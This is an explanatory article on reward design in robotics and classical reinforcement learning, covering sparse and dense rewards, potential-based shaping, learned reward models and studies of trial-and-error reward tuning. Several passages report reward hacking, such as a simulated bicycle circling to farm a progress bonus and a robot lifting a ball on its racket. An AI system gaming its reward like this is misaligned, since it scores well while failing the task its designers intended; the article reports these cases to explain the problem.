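# From hand-shaped to learned rewards in robotics and classical reinforcement learning

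## What is a reward function, and what would count as replacing a hand-written one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a number, the reward, over time. The reward function is the rule that produces this number at each step. For decades engineers in robotics and games wrote the rule themselves, as a formula that might, for example, add points for reaching the goal and subtract points for rough movement. Since the early 2000s researchers have also fitted reward functions to data, such as recordings of an expert doing the task.

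Robotics researchers use both hand-written and learned rewards today. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) lists many recent systems that learn from only a success signal, others that use step-by-step rewards written by engineers, and others that learn such rewards from human videos or large robot datasets. It is harder to say what the learned rewards have replaced. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge. Hand-written reward formulas seem like candidates for this kind of replacement, though researchers disagree about whether Sutton's argument applies to rewards at all.

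### The loop and the return

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cube and drop it in a bin. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the textbook Sutton wrote with Andrew Barto, works through a very similar case. At each time step t, the arm's controller receives a description of the situation, called the state Sₜ. Here the state contains the latest joint angles and velocities and the cube's position. The controller then picks an action Aₜ, which is the set of voltages for the motors. One step later it receives the next state and a reward Rₜ₊₁, which is always a single number. The controller picks actions using a learned rule called the policy, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to increase the reward the controller receives.

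"More" here means more in the long run. The quantity that training tries to maximise is the expected value of the return:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the arm gets 1 when the cube lands in the bin, which ends the attempt, and 0 at every other step. With γ = 0.99, a policy that needs 50 steps has a return of about 0.61 from the start, and one that needs 200 steps has about 0.14, so training favours the quicker policy. With γ = 1, both have a return of exactly 1, so even with a reward this simple, the designer has to decide whether speed should count. The textbook chapter has an exercise in which a maze robot gets +1 for escaping, with no discounting, and never gets better at escaping.

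### What goes into a hand-written formula

An engineer who wrote the arm's reward by hand might end up with something like this (the weights are only illustrative):

r = 10·[cube in bin] − d(gripper, cube) − d(cube, bin) − 0.01·j²

The bracket equals 1 when the cube is in the bin and 0 otherwise, d is a distance, and j measures how jerky the motion is.

The bracket alone is an outcome reward, or sparse reward. An untrained learner almost never receives it. In *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, Kober, Bagnell and Peters give the example of a table-tennis robot that is rewarded only for winning a match, which may happen too rarely for the robot to succeed within its lifetime. If every policy the robot tries scores zero, it cannot tell which came closer to winning.

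Adding the two distance terms makes the formula a dense reward, which *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) defines as one that gives informative feedback at every step or state transition. Many simulated tasks come in sparse and dense versions. In *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025), a humanoid that has to stand up gets either a reward of 1 once its centre of mass rises above 0.5 units or a reward that tracks that height as it rises.

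The distance terms are also shaping terms, because nobody wants the gripper near the cube for its own sake. "Dense" and "shaping" are easy to run together. Dense is about how often useful feedback arrives, and shaping is about why a term is there. A walking robot that gets reward at each step for forward motion has a dense reward with no shaping in it, provided forward motion is what the designer wants. Shaping terms carry a risk of reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well while failing at the intended task. Kober and colleagues describe a robot that should bounce a ball on a racket: if the reward includes the ball's distance from the desired highest point, many of the solutions that learning can settle on just lift the racket with the ball resting on it. (One restricted form, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the set of best policies unchanged.)

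The jerk penalty is a regularisation term. It contains no information about where the bin is, and an arm that never moves scores perfectly on it. Engineers include it so that the motors and gears can carry out the motion. The standard reward for a simulated walker combines several of these kinds of term. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give its formula as a bonus for survival, a reward for forward movement and a penalty for control effort.

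A learned reward, or reward model, replaces some or all of a hand-written formula with a function r_θ(s, a) whose parameters θ are fitted to data. *DenseReward* (2026), for example, predicts a reward for each step from camera images and a written instruction.

A reward can use data without being learned. A tracking reward, common for legged robots, is a hand-written formula that scores how closely the robot follows a recorded motion or a commanded speed. The formula may use a recording, but it isn't fitted to one. Other rewards are partly hand-written and partly learned. Yu and colleagues give a general form for rewards based on a goal g, R(s, g) = −d(φ(s), ψ(g)), where d is a distance measure and φ and ψ map the current state s and the goal into a common space. If φ and ψ just return raw coordinates, this is the arm's distance term again. If they are trained networks, the designer still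 chooses d, but φ and ψ are learned.

### Why a value function is something else

Most reinforcement-learning systems also learn a value function, and people sometimes take it for a learned reward, since both can be neural networks that turn a state into one number. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from there on:

v_π(s) = E_π[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

In the earlier arm example, with the plain outcome reward, γ = 0.99, and a policy that always finishes in 50 steps, the reward is 0 at every step but the last. The value starts at 0.61 and climbs to 1 just before the cube drops. It looks like a dense reward and shows the learner whether things are going well, but all of it comes from the outcome reward, without which the value function would have nothing to predict.

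Sutton credits self-play in Go with learning a value function, while the reward in such games can be as simple as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which doesn't have to be learned. Sometimes it is unclear whether a network is acting as a reward function, for example when it estimates how far a task has advanced. It is serving as the reward if the training algorithm maximises the sum of its outputs.

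### The pattern Sutton describes

The essay is short, and its core is a sequence of four historical observations:

1. Researchers often build their own knowledge into their systems.
2. Doing so always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher.
3. Later the approach plateaus, and it can even hold back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

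Sutton's explanation is that the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, yet most researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed, which would make human knowledge one of the few ways to improve performance. That assumption fails over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. He allows that using human knowledge and using more computation need not conflict in principle, but argues that in practice they compete for researchers' time, and that built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

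He cites chess, where massive search beat the world champion in 1997, and Go, where the same thing happened about twenty years later. He also cites speech recognition, where statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and computer vision, where deep networks replaced hand-designed features. He notes that the vision networks still use convolution and certain invariances, so some human structure remained.

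The second step makes the pattern hard to test. If built-in knowledge always helps at first, a hand-written reward that works well today fits both Sutton's account, which expects this at an early stage, and the view of a sceptic who expects it at every stage. Distinguishing between them requires following particular reward terms over years to see what happened to them.

### Four things that can happen to a term

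The engineer can replace the two distance terms in the arm's formula with a learned reward, which is a model fitted to data such as videos of people putting things in bins.

The engineer can also drop the term without replacing it when the outcome reward alone is enough. The arm may now start from a policy that sometimes succeeds, or a fast simulator may give it enough attempts to first succeed by chance.

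Or the term survives in a shorter list: the distance terms go, and the success bracket and the jerk penalty stay.

The hand-written reward may also stay in place. Simulation benchmarks still ship with long hand-written rewards. *RDA* (2026), a paper on automatic reward design, uses the official rewards from two robot benchmarks as its strong human baseline. In one of the two, HumanoidBench, the rewards break a task into components such as object tracking, balance penalties and closeness to the goal.

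Learning has replaced a hand-written reward term only if a learned reward now does what that term did. An arm trained on the success term alone still has a hand-written reward, though a very short one. More computation, better exploration or a better starting policy may have made the distance terms unnecessary, but none of these is a model of the reward. A shorter list of terms may also mean only that an engineer found out which ones never mattered. General methods may be responsible for either change, but neither shows that machines can learn what engineers used to specify.

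Real systems mix these outcomes, so each term of the reward has to be judged separately. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) compares against a method that fits a reward model to a vision-language model's preferences between pairs of images. To make the comparison fair, the experimenters add the task's own success reward to the reward model's output. The shaping in that setup is learned, but a person still wrote the definition of success.

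### Where human input sits once the formula is gone

Deleting a formula does not delete the knowledge in it. Some of that knowledge usually turns up elsewhere, in one of five places.

Demonstrations are the most obvious human input to a learned reward. Somebody has to perform the task, and the choice of what to perform determines what the reward model will treat as good. People also provide labels, by judging which of two attempts was better or marking how far a task has advanced. Labels can also come from a program. *DenseReward* gets many of its examples of failure by deliberately disturbing simulated runs and adding reward annotations to the results, and a person has to decide which disturbances to use.

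The success test behind a sparse reward still involves design choices. In one task in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, a robot hand gets a reward of 1 only if a block's rotation is within 0.1 radians of the target and its position is within 0.01 units. Looser tolerances would make it a different task.

Termination rules decide when an attempt ends. If a humanoid earns reward for every step it stays upright, ending the attempt at the first fall cuts off all the reward that would have followed. The rule then acts as a heavy penalty for falling, even though the reward formula doesn't include one.

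Simulator design, the broadest of the five, covers what the policy observes, what its actions control, where attempts begin and which goals it practises on. In *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) call all of this environment shaping and include the reward as one part. They took three simulated robots from a popular task suite, removed one hand-made design choice at a time, retrained, and scored every policy in an environment with no shaping. Higher scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

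| Hand-made choice removed | Robot hand | Humanoid | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Dense reward (sparse instead) | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Action space | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Observation space | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| Early termination | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Varied starting states | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Varied goals | 141,155 | not reported | −2,516 |

For the humanoid, the dense reward was among the less important choices. Removing it lowered the score by about 31%, while removing the hand-made observations or actions lowered it almost to zero. The robot hand needed the dense reward, but it also needed early termination and varied starting states. A claim that a robot was trained "without reward shaping" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rest of the set-up.

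Engineers can also deliberately shorten the reward formula and put their effort into the environment instead. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020), agents got a reward of 100 for completing a task, and the experimenters shaped the training environment rather than the reward. These agents did better on the test version of every task than agents with a distance-based bonus or a one-time bonus for handling the right resource.

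### What evidence would tell the outcomes apart

Suppose a team reports that an arm trained on a learned reward fills the bin as reliably as one trained on the full formula. This does not yet show that the learned reward replaced the distance terms, because they may have been unnecessary all along. The team needs another run with the success term alone. If that run does just as well, the distance terms were unnecessary and the learned reward replaced nothing. If it fails, the learned reward is providing guidance that the success term does not. To find out whether a shorter formula would be enough, the team needs further runs that delete terms one by one.

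All of these runs need the same task and the same measure of success. Returns under different reward functions are in different units, so comparing them directly is meaningless.

They also need the same training budget. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to rotate a crystal into a target orientation. The agent learned quickly with a dense reward that depended on the direction and size of each rotation. It learned more slowly with a flat −1 per step and +100 at the target, but performed just as well by the end of training. If the experimenters had stopped halfway, the dense reward would have looked essential. *RDA* guards against this by giving its success-only baseline as much computation as the method it tests. A fair budget for a learned reward would also include the hours people spent on demonstrations and labels.

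The sensors that a hand-written reward requires are easier to overlook. The hand-written dense rewards in the vision-language shaping paper use what the paper calls privileged task information, which the agent never receives. A simulator can supply an object's exact position directly, but on a physical robot somebody has to install a tracking system or leave that term out of the reward. If a reward model that works from camera images performs worse than such a formula in simulation, the formula had better information. If the model performs better on a real robot, the formula may have been impossible to compute there.

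Testing on real hardware matters most for the regularisation terms. Kober and colleagues note that hitting a table-tennis ball very hard may score well but also damage the robot, and that engineers penalise rapid changes in action because simple physical models capture their effects poorly. Because a simulated arm has no gears to strip, removing the jerk penalty in simulation may do no harm, and only a run on the physical arm can show whether the penalty was unnecessary.

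## Why did engineers shape rewards by hand, and what does potential-based shaping guarantee?

An outcome reward is hard to learn from because an untrained learner, like the table-tennis robot, may never earn it. If a task needs 20 correct moves in a row and a robot picks each move at random from four options, it succeeds about once in a trillion attempts.

Learning stays slow even after the first success. Many algorithms keep a table of Q-values, each estimating the return from taking a given action in a given state and acting well afterwards. After each step, the simplest methods correct one Q-value, using the reward just received and the Q-values of the next state. Consider a corridor with positions 0 to 4. Reaching position 4 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one attempt at the task), and nothing else earns reward. After the first success, only the Q-value for stepping right from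 position 3 has risen above zero. The Q-value for stepping right from position 2 can rise only on a later pass, and the one for position 1 later still. A task with thousands of steps therefore needs a great many successes.

Engineers dealt with both problems by rewarding partial progress, an idea from animal training. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, trace it to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who taught a rat to push a lever by rewarding any movement toward it.

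### Progress rewards on early robots

In 1992 Gullapalli and Barto used shaping to train a robot to press keys on a keyboard, according to a short history by Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011). Two years later Maja Matarić trained a group of mobile robots to forage for pucks and carry them home. A reward based only on the outcome would have been given only for delivering a puck. Matarić also rewarded intermediate events, such as picking up a puck, and added what she called progress estimators, which check during a behaviour whether the robot is getting closer to a particular subgoal. For example, a robot holding a puck could be rewarded for getting closer to home.

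Also in 1994, Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti called their approach robot shaping. According to Harutyunyan and colleagues, Dorigo and Colombetti translated an expert's instructions into reward for a real robot as it performed the task.

Hand-shaped rewards defined success and also encoded knowledge of how to do the task. Engineers could check that the two agreed only by training the robot and watching it.

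### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle, and then to ride it to a goal while balancing. In their first experiments with the goal, they rewarded the agent for riding towards it and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the reward on each lap while it was heading towards the goal.

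Klassen (2016) illustrates the failure with a numerical example in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each move in the right direction gives a bonus of 3. A step forward followed by a step back therefore gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this forever accumulates unlimited reward, which exceeds the 100 for reaching the goal.

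Discounting limits the return from the loop, but it may still be higher than the return from going straight to the goal. Suppose the agent starts at position 2 of the corridor with γ = 0.9 and receives a bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal. If it goes straight there, it receives 1 on the first step and 2 on the second, for a return of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. If it steps back and forth between positions 2 and 3, it receives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26.

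A smaller bonus can fix the problem in this corridor, but how small it must be depends on the discount factor γ. At the original γ, the goal route earns the highest return for any bonus below about 0.27. Raising γ to 0.99 gives later laps more weight and lowers the limit to about 0.02, so a bonus of 0.1, which was harmless before, now makes circling earn more than reaching the goal.

### The 1999 theorem

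Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that is safe at any size. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can express how promising the state looks. The shaping term for a step from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with higher potential generally brings a bonus, and moving back takes it away. The theorem is that if F has this form, the shaped reward R + F and the original reward R have the same optimal policies.

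Klassen lists the theorem's conditions. The task must be a Markov decision process, meaning that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. It must have finitely many states and actions. The potential must depend only on the state, and the shaping term must use the same γ as the task. If γ = 1, there must also be a final state that every policy is certain to reach and after which no more reward arrives.

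A short way to see why it works is to add up the shaping terms along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, discounting each one as the return does:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later potential. After T steps only two terms remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

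If the task goes on forever and γ is below 1, γᵀ shrinks to zero, and so does the first term. Shaping therefore adds only −Φ(s₀) to the return. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their order stays the same.

The cancellation works from any state onwards, so the Q-value of every action in state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), and the best action remains the best. Klassen points out that Q-values shift by this amount under every policy, including bad ones. A policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is therefore nearly optimal for the real task, which matters because training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

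In the corridor, let Φ(s) = s, except that Φ = 0 at the goal. On the goal route, the first step earns 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7. The second step includes the success reward of 1 and earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −2, so the return is 0.7 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.1. In the loop, each step right earns 0.7 and each step left earns 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2, so the return is −2.0. The goal route's return is 0.9 higher than the loop's, the same difference as without shaping, when the returns are 0.9 and 0.

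The step that completes the task has the lowest reward, because the agent loses a potential of 3 when it leaves position 3. An engineer who read the rewards one step at a time would probably think this was a bug.

### What "necessary" means

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse for a designer who knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions. If that designer adds a bonus that is not potential-based, there is some environment and some original reward for which the bonus leads to the wrong policy. People often summarise this by saying that the potential form is necessary, but Ng and colleagues note that other bonuses may be safe if the designer assumes more about the task.

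So a bonus without the potential form doesn't necessarily do harm in a particular task. The bonus of 0.1 at γ = 0.9 was harmless. A penalty for every step to the left in the corridor would be harmless too, although no potential function can produce it without also changing the reward for steps to the right. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. The same freedom makes it harder to infer a reward from behaviour, since many rewards fit equally well. Knowing only a little about the environment may not help much in finding such changes, though. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Jenner and colleagues established a similar converse in 2022 under weaker assumptions about the dynamics.

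An engineer who knows the task well can often use an ordinary bonus without causing problems, so the theorem is most useful to someone who doesn't know the task well enough to tell whether a bonus would cause them.

### Potentials at the end of an episode

The cancellation leaves a term γᵀΦ(s_T), which disappears when the task goes on forever. Most robot training runs in episodes that end, so the term remains. It depends on when and where the episode ends, and the policy influences both.

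Suppose the designer of the corridor uses Φ(s) = s − 10 at every position, including the goal. This potential also rises towards the goal, and each step changes it by the same amount as before. But the goal now has a potential of −6, which the agent can avoid receiving by never reaching the goal.

| Reward in the corridor (γ = 0.9, start at 2) | Straight to the goal | Back and forth between 2 and 3 |
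|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bonus of 1 per step towards the goal | 2.8 | 5.26 |
| Φ(s) = s, with 0 at the goal | −1.1 | −2.0 |
| Φ(s) = s − 10, with −6 at the goal | 4.04 | 8.0 |
| Φ(s) = s − 10, with 0 at the goal | 8.9 | 8.0 |

If the goal's potential stays at −6, the loop comes out ahead by almost 4, even though the shaping term follows the formula exactly. Setting the goal's potential to zero restores the gap of 0.9. Marek Grześ analysed this problem for episodic tasks in 2017 and likewise concluded that the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. If a simulator's time limit stops an attempt after 1,000 steps and the learner treats this as the end of the episode, the potential of the robot's last position must also be zero, whatever its usual value.

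Giving the final state a nonzero potential is a harmless mistake when γ = 1 and there is only one final state, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. Klassen's picture of the repaired bicycle example has a potential of 9 at the goal, and the example still works.

### Changing potentials and arbitrary advice

A designer may want to revise the potential during training, for instance because the learner itself has discovered which states are promising. In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that change over time. The shaping term becomes

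F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent reached s and t′ the time at which it reached s′. The sum cancels as before, provided that the potential subtracted on leaving a state is the same number that was added on entering it. If the program recalculates the potential between those two moments, a remainder is left over at each step.

Some advice is hard to express as a potential, even one that changes over time. People often know which action is good without being able to score states. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the example of an expert who wants to encourage action a in two states, s₁ and s₂. One extension of the theorem allows potentials for pairs of states and actions, so the expert sets Φ(s₁, a) = Φ(s₂, a) = 1. If action a leads from s₁ to s₂, the shaping term without discounting is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent gets no extra reward for taking a in s₁.

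Harutyunyan and colleagues let the expert write any advice reward R† and had the computer find a matching potential. Alongside its main Q-values, the learner trains a second value function on −R† and uses its current estimates as a changing potential. Once this second function converges, the shaping term equals R† on average. They claimed that the shaping still left the optimal policy unchanged.

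They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, where the advice was a reward of 1 for every move right or down. When they added the advice directly, performance got worse over time as the agent discovered that it could keep collecting this reward forever. When they converted the advice into a potential first, the agent learned considerably faster than one with no advice. They also tested a cart that has to balance a pole, with advice to push the cart in the direction the pole leans. The agent with the converted advice balanced the pole reliably after about 30 of the 100 episodes and beat the alternatives.

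The claim is wrong. The method is meant to make the shaping term equal R† on average at every step. If it does, the agent maximises R + R†, just as it would if someone had added the advice directly to the reward. No method can reproduce an arbitrary bonus faithfully and also guarantee that the bonus won't change the best policy.

The error is in the term left over after the cancellation. Harutyunyan and colleagues calculated this term at the start of learning, where it is −Φ₀(s, a), and set the initial potential to zero to remove it. But the agent keeps choosing actions after the potential is no longer zero. The leftover term is then the current −Φₜ(s, a), which differs between actions and can change which one looks best. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), by Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues including Harutyunyan, showed the flaw in theory and in experiments.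 Its replacement method leaves the reward unchanged. It learns the value of the advice separately, uses that value to bias the choice of actions, and gradually removes the bias. The 2015 learning curves may still be accurate, since faster learning over 100 episodes doesn't show which policy the learner would end up with.

### Why the choice of potential still matters

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policies, but it doesn't guarantee that a learner will find one faster. A potential that is zero everywhere satisfies the theorem's conditions but gives no help, and a potential that rewards moving away from the goal satisfies them too.

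The ideal potential is the task's optimal value function V*, the return that the best policy would get from each state. In the corridor, V* is 1 at position 3, 0.9 at position 2 and 0.81 at position 1. With these as potentials, every step towards the goal earns exactly 0 and every step back earns less than 0. On the last step, the reward of 1 for success cancels the drop in potential from 1 to 0. A step back from position 2 earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9, or about −0.17. An agent that looked only one step ahead would therefore act perfectly. But anyone who can write down V* has already solved the task, so in practice designers approximate it.

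Ng and colleagues tried this on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step costs 1 with no discounting, and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An agent that aims for the goal makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per step, which suggests the potential

Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal in squares) / 0.8

Learning was much faster with Φ₀ than without shaping. Half of Φ₀, a poor estimate of the true values, helped as well.

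A second grid was harder because the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Distance to the goal is a poor measure of progress here because the next flag may lie in the opposite direction, so the potential was based on the number of flags collected. With n flags collected and t as an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly, the potential was −((5 − n − 0.5)/5)·t, so each flag raises it by a fifth of t. This crude potential sped up learning, and a more finely tuned one did better still. In both grids, the algorithm refined a rough solution supplied by a person.

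Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for a learner with tabular Q-values, adding the shaping term has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial Q-values. If a learner with shaping and a learner with these higher initial values have the same experiences, they make identical updates at every step. The proof is by induction. As long as the past updates match, the shaping term in the first learner's next update equals the difference that the initial values make in the second learner's. Their Q-values therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that picks actions by comparing Q-values behaves the same for both. This covers the usual exploration methods. For such cases, Wiewiora advised setting the initial values and skipping the shaping.

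The equivalence also means that a badly chosen potential can slow learning, just as bad starting Q-values can. Wiewiora cites earlier results on goal-finding tasks. If the Q-values start below their true values, the time needed to reach the goal even once can grow exponentially with the size of the task. If they start above, the time grows only polynomially in deterministic environments, because the agent tries something new whenever a result falls short of its estimate.

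Robots with continuous states and neural networks don't have a table to fill in, so the shaping term remains a practical way to supply the same information. Designers can easily miss how the scale of the potential then affects learning. With Φ(s) = s and γ = 0.9, a step right from position s earns a shaping reward of 0.9 − 0.1s. In a corridor longer than the one above, this turns negative after position 9, so the agent loses reward for moving toward the goal. It would lose more by going back, so the ranking of actions is intact, but a learner whose Q-values start near zero will at first abandon the correct action after trying it. Müller and Kudenko, in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), derive how adding a constant to the potential can correct this without changing the preferences it encodes. The constant leaves the optimal policy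 unchanged, as the theorem guarantees, but it affects how fast agents learn in the paper's grid worlds and simple control tasks.

Human knowledge serves the same purpose in potential-based shaping as in an ordinary bonus, but the theorem limits the damage when that knowledge is wrong. A person or a model still has to supply it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, for example, takes its potentials from a vision-language model.

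### Why most engineers did without the guarantee

Despite the theorem, most hand-written robot rewards are plain sums of weighted terms. There are decent reasons for this, apart from habit.

Engineers add many of the terms, such as the jerk penalty, to change which policy is best. A potential-based version could not do this, by the theorem. The guarantee is only relevant to shaping terms in the strict sense, such as the distance between gripper and cube.

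The guarantee also applies to optimal and near-optimal policies, while an engineer has a fixed training budget and uses whatever policy training produces. If a robot trained with an ordinary distance bonus fills the bin, a proof that the bonus could have distorted the task gives the engineer little reason to rewrite the bonus.

An ordinary bonus is also easier to write and to read. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) compared the two forms on a simulated humanoid. For a term that tracks a target, the direct form rewards the current quality of tracking at each step. The potential-based form rewards improvement from one step to the next, so a robot that is already tracking perfectly receives almost no reward for continuing. The potential-based form gave only marginal gains in learning speed, but it was much less sensitive to how the designer scaled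 the terms, which helps anyone who would otherwise spend days adjusting weights.

### What trial and error produces

Without a guarantee, engineers judge a reward by training with it, watching the result and adjusting. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of this trial and error. They begin with Sutton and Barto's textbook advice that a reward should communicate what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. They note that the same textbook includes an agent whose reward breaks this rule by adding a bonus for exploration.

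The test task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent can move, eat or drink. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again. The true measure of success is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function for this task assigns one number to each of four states: hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, thirsty but not hungry, and neither. In that order, the outcome reward is [0, 0, 1, 1].

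Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions, covering every combination of nine possible values except those that obviously reward the wrong thing. They trained Q-learning agents with each function, ten times per setting, and ranked the functions by the true measure, added up over 2,000 training episodes. When they changed the discount rate or the learning rate, the rankings barely agreed, scoring between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This suggests that how well a reward function works depends on those settings.

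The differences can be large. Over 1,000 further runs, the average score for the function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] was between about 5,000 and 20,000 at γ = 0.99, and between about 87,000 and 102,000 at γ = 0.8.

They repeated the exercise with four learning algorithms, three of which use neural networks, and 107 reward functions that people had written. Agreement between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One function scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, so A2C practically never learned the task. In five of the six pairs, the two algorithms had different best functions. In the remaining pair, A2C and PPO, both did best with the plain outcome reward.

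Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, because a reward that people have tuned with one algorithm may contain hidden assumptions about that algorithm. Some of the disagreement they measured at different values of γ is the bicycle problem again, since a shaped reward can have a different optimal policy at a different discount rate, as with the corridor bonus of 0.1. With ten runs per function, a ranking of thousands is also fairly noisy. But the large gaps held up over many more runs, and discounting can't explain the gaps between algorithms that used the same γ.

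This affects how to interpret comparisons between algorithms. If a team tunes a reward until its new method works, then removes one component of the method and sees performance fall, the component may be valuable, or the reward may have been tuned around it. Similarly, a hand-written reward that looks indispensable on a benchmark may be necessary only for the algorithm its designers used.

Booth and colleagues then recruited 30 people with reinforcement learning experience from four US research universities, including 17 PhD students and seven advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the food-and-water task, with a $10 bonus for finishing in the top ten. Every available algorithm could learn from the outcome reward alone, yet 97% of participants shaped the reward. They tried 4.1 different reward functions on average.

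Although the world had only 16 or 36 squares, most participants' final rewards failed to encode the task. The reward's optimal policy matched the true task for 83% of participants when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

The participants' comments suggest why. Most of them (83%) judged how good each situation was and assigned rewards to match. One ranked being neither hungry nor thirsty best, followed by being only hungry, only thirsty, and both, and chose the reward [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. The optimal policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, because the agent collects 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and walking to the food isn't worth the risk of getting thirsty. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

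A ranking of how good each state is would make a sensible potential. If that participant's four numbers had been used as Φ, with Φ set to zero at the end of the episode, the theorem would have guaranteed that they didn't change the optimal policy. The participants were in effect writing a rough value function and using it as the reward, so potential-based shaping may suit the way people think, despite its neglect.

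Overfitting appeared in this study as well. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had earlier discarded a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. One of them discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. This criterion is rather harsh, since participants only had to find a reward that worked with the algorithm they chose. Under an alternative that averages over three algorithms, 46% had overfitted. The study also covered only one toy task, with an hour of work per person, and most participants were students. Professional engineers with weeks to work might catch more of their mistakes.

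They do seem to work in the same way. In a separate survey, Booth and colleagues asked 24 practitioners from two universities and two large companies about the reward function they had designed most recently. Half of these functions were for robotics tasks. Twenty-two practitioners (92%) had refined theirs by trial and error, and 15 said that they had shaped it. Only four reported no suboptimal behaviour after training. Seven had caught the agent exploiting a loophole, and 13 had changed the reward because performance had stalled at an unsatisfactory level. Six had got their initial reward from demonstrations rather than relying only on a formula of their own. At least four of those six then adjusted it by hand, since only two people in the survey had avoided trial and error.

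## What became of shaped rewards in games?

The rules of every competitive game define who has won, so the outcome can serve as a reward. Designers can therefore compare shaping terms with training on the outcome alone. In backgammon, chess and Go, the outcome turned out to be enough. For longer video games, most designers kept some hand-written terms, and a few used a search procedure to choose their weights.

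### Board games needed only the result

TD-Gammon, the backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, learned by playing against itself, with the result of each game as its reward. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at Go in 2016, used the same kind of reward. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) gives AlphaGo's reward as 0 at every step until the game ends, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. AlphaZero, a successor that also plays chess and shogi, kept this scheme, with 0 for a draw.

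Even this reward required a choice of rules. Go rule sets can give different winners in rare cases, so AlphaGo's designers used one that gives every finished game a computable score.

Self-play solves the problem of the table-tennis robot that never wins a match and so never gets a reward to learn from. When a program plays Go against itself, one side always wins, so even two unskilled players receive rewards of +1 and −1 in their first game. The opponent then improves along with the learner, so wins never become too rare or too easy to learn from.

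Search also helps, because the program has the exact rules and can try out moves before choosing one. A value function trained on past results estimates how good the resulting positions are, providing the move-by-move guidance that an engineer might otherwise have written as a shaping term. Because the programs didn't need shaping, nobody had to replace it with a learned reward.

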